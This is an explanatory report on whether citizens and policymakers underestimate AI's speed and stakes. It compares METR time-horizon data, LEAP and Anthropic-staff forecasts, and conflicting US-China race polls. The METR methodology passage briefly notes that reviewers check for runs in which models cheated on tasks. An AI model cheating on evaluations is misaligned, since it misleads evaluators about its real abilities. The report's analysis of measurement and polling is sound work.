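# Public understanding of AI as a strategic race: do citizens and policymakers underestimate its pace and scale?

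## The claim and the facts against which to test it

A strategic race is a contest in which countries or companies speed up a technology because they fear what will happen if a rival gets there first. This description fits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. American and Chinese companies compete to build these models, and each country's government restricts what the other side can buy. Many people who work on frontier AI or write about it complain that voters and legislators underestimate how fast it is moving and how much is at stake. If they are right, democracies are basing policy on a misunderstanding of the technology. If they are wrong, much campaigning misjudges how well the public understands AI.

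People who think citizens and policymakers underestimate AI's pace and scale seldom put the claim in one testable sentence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the supposed point at which AI progress feeds on itself. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) quotes the remark and disputes it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called one recent finding "a much bigger deal than it might sound at first" in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the same finding that "we are running out of time" in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Others just post METR's chart of AI progress. According to Transformer's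 *Against the METR graph*, engineers and businesspeople share it endlessly, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

Some critics think the public overestimates AI's pace and scale. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AI companies exaggerate and that the media help them. They say that a widely reported hacking incident was mainly due to poor security and that celebrated mathematical results were less new than they looked.

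### Four separate judgements

A person can misjudge what AI can do now, how fast it improves, the scale of its consequences, or who is ahead, and can be wrong about one but not the others.

Suppose a pollster interviews Dana, a bookkeeper in Ohio. She has read that an AI helped solve a long-standing open problem, and she says, correctly, that AI can do original mathematics. She assumes that models improve a little every year, as cars do, which is far too slow. She expects half the jobs in her trade to vanish within ten years, and nobody can know yet whether she is right. She also believes that China has the best models, which is false. Dana underestimates the speed of AI progress. On its consequences, a survey can establish only whether she expects more or less than experts do, and experts disagree. Her mistake about China isn't an underestimate of AI, and it may well make the race seem more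 urgent to her.

How worried people are about AI doesn't show how fast they expect it to improve. Someone who is very worried may be thinking of scam calls in cloned voices or the data center going up near her house, which would bother her even if progress stopped tomorrow. An investor who expects AI to do most office work by 2030, and to grow rich from it, may not worry at all. The common answer that AI is developing "too fast" compares its pace with the pace the respondent would like, so someone who thinks progress is slow could still give that answer. The level of worry in a poll is therefore only weak evidence for or against the claim that people underestimate AI's speed.

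### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how capable AI is and how fast it is improving is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks that a program can mark. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. A model, equipped with tools, then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a curve to the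 results. In simple form, the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*).

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need; the model usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that would take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

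The values have risen steeply. Wijk and colleagues put OpenAI's o3, which METR first listed in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. By January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led at about five hours, and the next month its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about twelve (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published a new round with much longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays an account in The Information, a technology news site, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now manage tasks of about a working week.

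The growth rate has risen too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal's figure for late 2026 is 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. The horizon a little more than triples in a year at the long-run rate and grows tenfold at Faisal's.

Even specialists have both underestimated and overestimated this curve. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too low. Greenblatt had earlier thought there was a reasonable case for eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over a quarter of that.

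The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. For its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the human times for the rest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November suite again relies mostly on estimated human times, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty about human times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation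 and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time does not imply steady progress in the underlying ability.

The larger dispute is about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on tasks inside the two companies. Faisal reports that Naam's horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Part of that gap is probably an artefact, because METR times outsiders who are new to the code, while a company's own staff know it and work faster. Naam's comparison values are also extrapolations from another index. But it is hard to explain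 a factor of 30 this way, and other evidence also suggests that models are weaker at ordinary work than METR's chart implies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best model did rise from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

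Someone who doubts that AI can do a week of well-specified programming is out of date, but someone who says that AI cannot yet do her job may be right. A survey question has to name the task to distinguish between them.

### The pace in late 2026

AI has begun to contribute to original mathematics. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had helped solve long-standing open problems before its release.

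Two tests that were meant to last can also no longer measure much further improvement. In the same announcement, the company reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. There is still room for improvement on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

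The finding that alarmed Cotra and Mowshowitz is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff reached this conclusion, published in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

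Cotra thinks the figure is bigger than it sounds because of the inputs progress requires. Model capability depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor must grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, she estimates that the increase needed now is around tenfold, close to what Anthropic staff informally report. Each step rests on an assumption, and she calls the result very uncertain.

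The doubling is also less certain than headlines suggest. When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4, and Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, a weakness Naam also sees in the time horizon. Still, even a factor of 1.4 means that progress is accelerating, so on this evidence a citizen who assumes a constant pace underestimates it.

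### The contest between the United States and China

The strongest public models are American. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The order varies by subject, and Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering. Newer versions from the same two companies have since taken the top places. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the strongest American models by some months. The perceived lead, meaning which country people believe is ahead, need not match the scores.

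Both governments use export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. In 2020, China added several AI technologies, including personalized recommendation algorithms, to its catalogue of restricted exports. Because developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, the size of the American lead depends partly on policy.

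None of this shows whether "race" is the best description of AI policy. Race framing presents that policy mainly as a contest to be won or lost, and a person can know exactly who leads and still reject that framing.

### What polls and experiments can show

Pollsters ask a sample of people the same questions and estimate how many in the whole population would give each answer. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, chance alone can move a result by about three percentage points either way. A poll can show that Dana's view of China is common but not what caused it, and small changes in wording can shift the answers. Polls also give little information about salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds and affects their vote. Dana may tell a pollster that AI is a grave danger but never think about it when voting.

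Researchers use survey experiments to test whether information changes people's minds. They might show the time-horizon chart to a random half of respondents, then ask everyone how fast AI is improving. Because the halves are random, any difference between them too large to be chance can be attributed to the chart. With 500 people in each half, the difference would have to be about six percentage points or more. These experiments are usually limited because respondents answer minutes after reading, without hearing a counterargument, and their answers may not predict what they do.

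A field experiment measures how people behave in their ordinary roles. Researchers might email legislators about AI, assign the wording at random, and count who replies or agrees to a meeting. This reaches officials who would never fill in a questionnaire. But an aide may write the reply, and agreeing to a meeting does not show how fast a legislator thinks AI is moving.

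## Forecasts by the public, experts and AI company staff

If voters underestimate AI, they would forecast slower progress than experts do, and actual progress would be faster than they forecast. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make accurate predictions, has collected evidence on this through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month, it asks experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public the same questions. On most questions the public expects less progress than the experts do, but the experts have often expected too little themselves.

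### Who answers LEAP's questions

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), 339 experts took part in the first three surveys: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 AI company employees and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of them finished a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services.

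The 1,400 members of the public are less typical of Americans than the respondents in an ordinary poll. The institute used the online research platform CloudResearch Connect to invite about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people who had not gone beyond high school, because it had too few of both. It weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party, but weighting cannot correct for these people's willingness to take long surveys about the future. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each wave, while Pew Research Center, a large polling organization, aims for surveys of ten to fifteen minutes. LEAP's public respondents are therefore probably better informed about AI than Americans in general.

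Careless answers do not appear to explain why the public's forecasts are low. The institute compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

LEAP also rewards accuracy, which few surveys do. It pays according to proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. A well-known example is the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event probability *q* receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If she privately believes the chance is *p*, the penalty she should expect is

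*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating in either direction costs her money.

### What the three groups expect

Murphy and colleagues cover the waves of mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on Wave 4, from late 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* on Wave 8, from April and May 2026. These are some of the median forecasts:

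| Question | Wave | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists in 2030 | 1–3 | 18% | 10% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 1–3 | 75% | 50% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centers in 2030 | 4 | 92 GW | 83 GW |
| Year by which three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 4 | 2032 | 2031 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 8 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
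| Year in which AI does eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 8 | 2030 | 2037 |

The public's forecasts are mostly lower than the experts', but the public still expects progress. LEAP told participants that AI was assisting about 2% of work hours at the time. The public's median forecast was five times that share, and the experts' was nine times. A later version of the research behind the 2% figure suggests that the true share was nearer 4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read yearly survey of the field, gives the experts' forecast for work hours as 80%, apparently by mistake, which makes a gap of eight percentage points look like one of seventy.

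The medians also hide a great deal of overlap, with many Americans expecting faster progress than many experts do. Across the questions where a higher answer clearly means faster progress, a randomly chosen expert was only 16% more likely than chance to give a higher answer than a randomly chosen member of the public.

In Wave 8, experts and the public disagreed more about the longer term. Their forecasts of how long a task AI would manage at 80% success by the end of 2026 were less than half an hour apart. But they differed by seven years on when that figure would reach eight hours, although eight hours is less than two doublings away from either group's answer for 2026. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, 2028. LEAP's public therefore seems to know roughly where AI stands but expects improvement to be much slower from here.

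Experts and superforecasters have also raised their expectations of AI's impact, while the public's have hardly changed. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, in Wave 8, LEAP asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, because they concern AI's consequences by 2040.

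### Anthropic's staff and other Americans

The gap is much wider when the informed group works at a frontier AI company. Anthropic's study *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the company's own staff. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees from every department, using mostly the same questions. In one set of questions, respondents estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, whether or not anyone would use it for that task.

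AI company staff and US adults nearly agreed about what AI can do today, but 91% of staff thought it would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half the staff also thought that by 2030 AI could take over at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs.

As in Wave 8 of LEAP, the groups had similar views of today's AI but very different expectations of its future. The two surveys, one of practised forecasters and one of an ordinary online panel, both suggest that people can have a fair idea of what AI is like today and still expect it to improve slowly.

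The survey's method affects how to interpret the 39%. Park (2026), in the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, notes that the adults came from an opt-in panel that excludes people who don't use the internet. Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers dropped those answers. Including them would have lowered the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the 39% rose to 44%, the biggest change on any item. Public expectations may be catching up a little, or the panel may have been different that month.

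Anthropic's employees work with AI more than almost anyone. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents, programs that carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A non-technical employee would need half the week to read everything her agents wrote. These employees have seen more than most people of what AI does when an organization rebuilds its work around it, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. But there is reason to doubt that those forecasts apply to a hospital or a school district, where far less of the work is text and code.

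Staff may also have held these beliefs before they joined. People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and a single survey cannot separate that from what they learned once there. The company has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI too, because they help it attract customers and investors. Its staff may still be right, but their 91% can't be treated as the correct answer against which to judge the public's 39%.

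Sacher and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. The groups seem to agree on how AI affects jobs but disagree on how much AI will be able to do. Anthropic staff also reported larger time savings, with 59% saying that AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work.

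The researchers then used Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth that each person's answers implied for 2030. The median was 17.1% a year for staff and 5.4% for US adults. Even the lower figure is about twice the usual growth rate of the American economy in recent decades. The model derived it from people's separate beliefs about AI, and few respondents would have named such a figure themselves.

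### Hope and job losses

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, another well-known comparison of the two groups, instead measures their attitudes to AI. It draws on a survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and another of AI experts. The experts were far more positive about AI's potential, including for jobs (Pew Research Center, 2025). Stanford HAI reports that 73% of experts but only 23% of the public are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 84% and 44% for medical care.

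In LEAP's Wave 8, too, only 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and almost 70% of superforecasters. These questions measure hope, which, like worry, is weak evidence of how fast someone expects AI to improve. The answers therefore don't prove that the public fails to grasp what is coming.

The public expects AI to disrupt employment more than experts do. According to Stanford HAI, 64% of Americans think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people underestimate AI in every respect.

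This doesn't necessarily make the public more far-sighted than the experts, because expectations of job losses have been too high before. Respondents to McKinsey's surveys of companies expected more job cuts than followed, even though they had a direct view of their own firms' plans and were looking only a short way ahead. However, the twenty-year forecasts cover a much longer period, and a slow start doesn't rule out large losses later.

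LEAP's question about tiny companies has a similar result. The public expected three firms with five or fewer employees each to reach a value of $10 billion by 2031, one year earlier than experts did and two years earlier than superforecasters. The one-year difference between the public's and experts' medians is small, but the public usually forecasts slower progress than experts do. A giant company run by a handful of people with AI is easy to picture, while a benchmark score means little to most people. That may be why the public's forecasts lag more on FrontierMath than on data centers, although LEAP did not test this.

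### Forecasts against outcomes

The best record of past forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions.

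Both groups badly underestimated AI. Four of the questions concerned tests of ability: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects; QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for the world's best school mathematicians. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what then happened:

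| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' lead on the last question was small when measured by the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. Their forecast of 8.6% scored 0.84, and the forecast of 2.3% scored 0.95. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

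The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (experts) of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable power to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. But their errors on the four AI questions were not independent, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models after 2022 would have made all four forecasts wrong.

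The institute also gave questions to a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median tournament participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of participants. The score covers all the resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, so it is weak evidence of whether the public's forecasts for AI in particular were too low. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, partly because so many questions concerned things that change slowly.

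Forecasters have been more accurate over shorter periods when they focused on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For an older version of OSWorld, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest of these errors was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The larger errors were again underestimates, but these forecasters had clearly recognized how fast AI was advancing.

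LEAP's experts did worse on hard programming problems. In Wave 4, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast. A commenter on the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The improvement in ability was therefore smaller than the percentages imply.

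The Wave 8 forecasts became outdated almost as quickly. On May 8, 2026, with the survey still open, METR put the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median for the end of the year and was close to the experts'. By late 2026 the eight-hour mark was near or already past. The extrapolated horizons that Naam used for comparison work out at nearly nine hours for OpenAI and about six for Google, at 80% success on METR's kind of task, the measure LEAP asked about. If these are roughly right, the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 was at least a year too late, and the public's forecast of 2037 was about a decade too late.

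Experts and the public also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. For 2030, experts forecast 75% and the public 50% on the easiest three of its four tiers. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly solved even the hardest tier.

On some questions about pace, AI progress has already exceeded every group's forecasts, and the public's were the lowest. This supports the claim that citizens underestimate the speed of AI progress. A legislator who had asked LEAP's experts for advice on these questions in 2025 would also have received forecasts that were too low.

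Overestimates of AI progress are harder to check because the boldest predictions are mostly about 2027 and later. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of frontier AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. With 2026 nearly over, the early end of that range looks wrong, since the leading models fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test.

### Which experts?

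LEAP's experts differ more from the company leaders than from the public on most questions. In Wave 8, the median expert forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. An AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry long before it outperformed 90% of wedding planners. Some of the gap between LEAP's 2050 forecast and the optimism of Anthropic's staff therefore comes from differences in the questions. Timelines in other surveys of the public, such as the American AIMS survey and several in Sweden, also vary with the wording.

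Experts gave a median date of 2050 on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median probability of that was 80%. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance that AGI exists by 2050 (half of 80%) and about a 20% chance that it exists by 2039. The forecast was for the year in which more than half of LEAP's own panelists would agree that AGI exists, which will be later than its actual arrival if the panel is slow to acknowledge it.

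An earlier question of this kind caused confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked participants to predict how LEAP's panelists would describe progress when that year came. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could have answered 25% if she thought a quarter of her colleagues would call it rapid. The institute reworded the result as a predicted share of panelists after the pseudonymous blogger titotal and others explained the problem, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

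The experts also disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total spread in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and about half to differences between people. The quarter of experts with the highest forecasts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up more than half of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest forecasts expected less than 10%. Profession explains little of this disagreement, since economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and people in the industry gave similar answers on average.

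That last finding appears to conflict with the survey of Anthropic's staff, who expect far more. But LEAP's industry group is broader, as only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. People at the top AI companies were also less willing to take part. They made up 18% of those the institute first set out to survey but 8% of those who answered. The institute gave their answers extra weight to compensate, which barely changed the results, but weighting cannot recover the views of people who declined.

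The size of the public's error depends on which experts it is measured against. An American who expects AGI around 2050 agrees with LEAP's median expert but expects it more than twenty years later than the heads of the AI companies do. Accuracy on short-term questions may not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

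## Polls on the contest with China

Two polls published in June and July 2026 asked Americans whether the United States or China was ahead in AI, and the results were nearly opposite. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many people named China as named the United States. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports a survey by the London consultancy Public First in which more than twice as many Americans named the United States as named China.

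| Which country is ahead in AI? | Pew | Public First (US respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12% | 51% |
| China | 36% | 24% |
| Equal | 18% | no such answer |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

### Why the two polls disagree

The answer options explain part of the conflict. *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, by Wilkins, reports that 25% of Public First's respondents answered "don't know". That brings the poll's three answers to exactly 100%, so a tie wasn't an option. Americans who thought the two countries were level had to pick one or say they didn't know, and many may have picked their own. But even if all of the 18% who called the countries level in Pew's poll had done so, the American share would have been only 30%. Removing the option of a tie also can't explain why fewer people named China. Respondents who would have chosen a tie had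 to move to the remaining answers, so China's share should have stayed at 36% or risen, but it was 12 points lower.

The wording differed too. Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, while Public First asked about "capability and innovation". Americans may associate innovation with Silicon Valley. If so, the effect was limited to them, because more people named China than the United States when asked the same question in Canada (40% to 27%) and Britain (44% to 26%).

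Differences between the samples probably matter less. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from a panel it recruits by mail from randomly chosen home addresses. Commercial polls often use online panels that people choose to join, and if Public First did so, its respondents probably used AI more than most Americans. But only 16% of AI chatbot users in Pew's survey put the United States ahead, compared with 9% of non-users. Men were the group most likely to name the United States, at 18%, so no mix of these groups would produce 51%.

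The results of an earlier Gallup poll are closer to Pew's. In 2025, Gallup asked how the United States was doing in AI development compared with other countries. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 12% said it was moving ahead, 22% falling behind and 34% keeping pace, while 32% were unsure. Gallup's question differs slightly from Pew's, because a country can be in front and still be losing ground. But both organizations use randomly recruited panels, and both found that about one American in eight saw the country as ahead or pulling ahead and about a third had no opinion. Pew's result therefore deserves more weight than Public First's, although some of the conflict between them remains unexplained. Asking Pew's question to a random half of one sample and Public First's to the other half would show how much of the conflict is due to wording.

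In 11 of the 15 countries Public First polled, more people named China than the United States. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes "a clear majority" for China in each of the 11, which is wrong for at least Canada, France, Britain and Mexico, where the share was between 40% and 49%. Chen reports that people nonetheless trusted American AI models more, with a net trust score (the share who trust them minus the share who don't) of +16, compared with −8 for Chinese models.

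### Which answer is right

The United States is ahead if judged by the strongest public models, and 12% of respondents to Pew and 51% of respondents to Public First said it was ahead. Answering "equal" was closer to the truth than answering "China", since the two countries' leading models are only a few percentage points apart on hard benchmarks, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by The Next Web. However, Pew did not define "more advanced", and a respondent thinking of models that anyone can download would have been right to name China.

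Many Americans therefore overrate China's position. This is a factual error about AI, but it gives little support to the complaint that voters don't see what is at stake in the contest, because a person who thinks China is ahead knows there is a contest and believes the United States is losing it. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 85% agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI. Another article on that survey, Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, reports that 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. In early 2026, 43% of the 1,330 adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) expected AI to have a negative effect on relations with China over the next ten years, and 5% expected a positive one.

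These polls do not show that the public understands the contest in any detail. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that 68% of adults in June 2026 considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. But in Pew's survey the same month, a third could not say which of the two countries was ahead, and most of the rest named the wrong one.

### Whether leading matters

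In spring 2025, the research organization RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% chose 6 or higher. A year later, 43% of respondents to a Pew survey called American leadership extremely or very important.

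The apparent steep fall comes almost entirely from the organizations' different cutoffs. A score of 6 on RAND's scale is just above the midpoint, and someone who chose it would probably have told Pew that leadership was "somewhat" important. Another 34% of Pew's respondents gave that answer, bringing the total to 77%, a little above RAND's 72%. By a stricter measure, about 45% of RAND's respondents chose 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43%. In Gallup's 2025 poll, a similar 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

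About three-quarters of Americans think leading is at least somewhat important, and somewhat fewer than half think it matters a great deal. RAND went further and concluded that the public sees AI as a "must-win domain of strategic competition". Its figures support this for the 37% who chose 10 on its scale, but hardly for those who chose 6. In RAND's survey, 15% chose 4 or lower, and in Pew's, 22% said that leading was not too important or not important at all.

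RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader. The answers were nearly the same, with 72% choosing 6 or higher and 38% choosing 10.

Americans are keener to lead in AI than they are confident of doing so. Only 15% of Gallup's respondents in 2025 were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) compares this with a 1965 Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is loose because the 1965 question was about the present and the 2025 question was about the future. Pew's question about the present is a closer match, and its 12% makes the contrast with 1965 even larger. Public First's 51% would remove the contrast, so the claim that Americans have lost the confidence of the space race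 depends heavily on which poll is used.

### What people would give up for the lead

When pollsters ask about each goal separately, respondents can call all of them important. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, asked 2,140 adults about government goals for AI this way in September 2026 (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, AP story carried by Fortune, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

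Far fewer people put the race first when they have to choose between speed and safety rules. In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Only 9% chose speed, while 80% chose the rules and 11% were unsure. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules.

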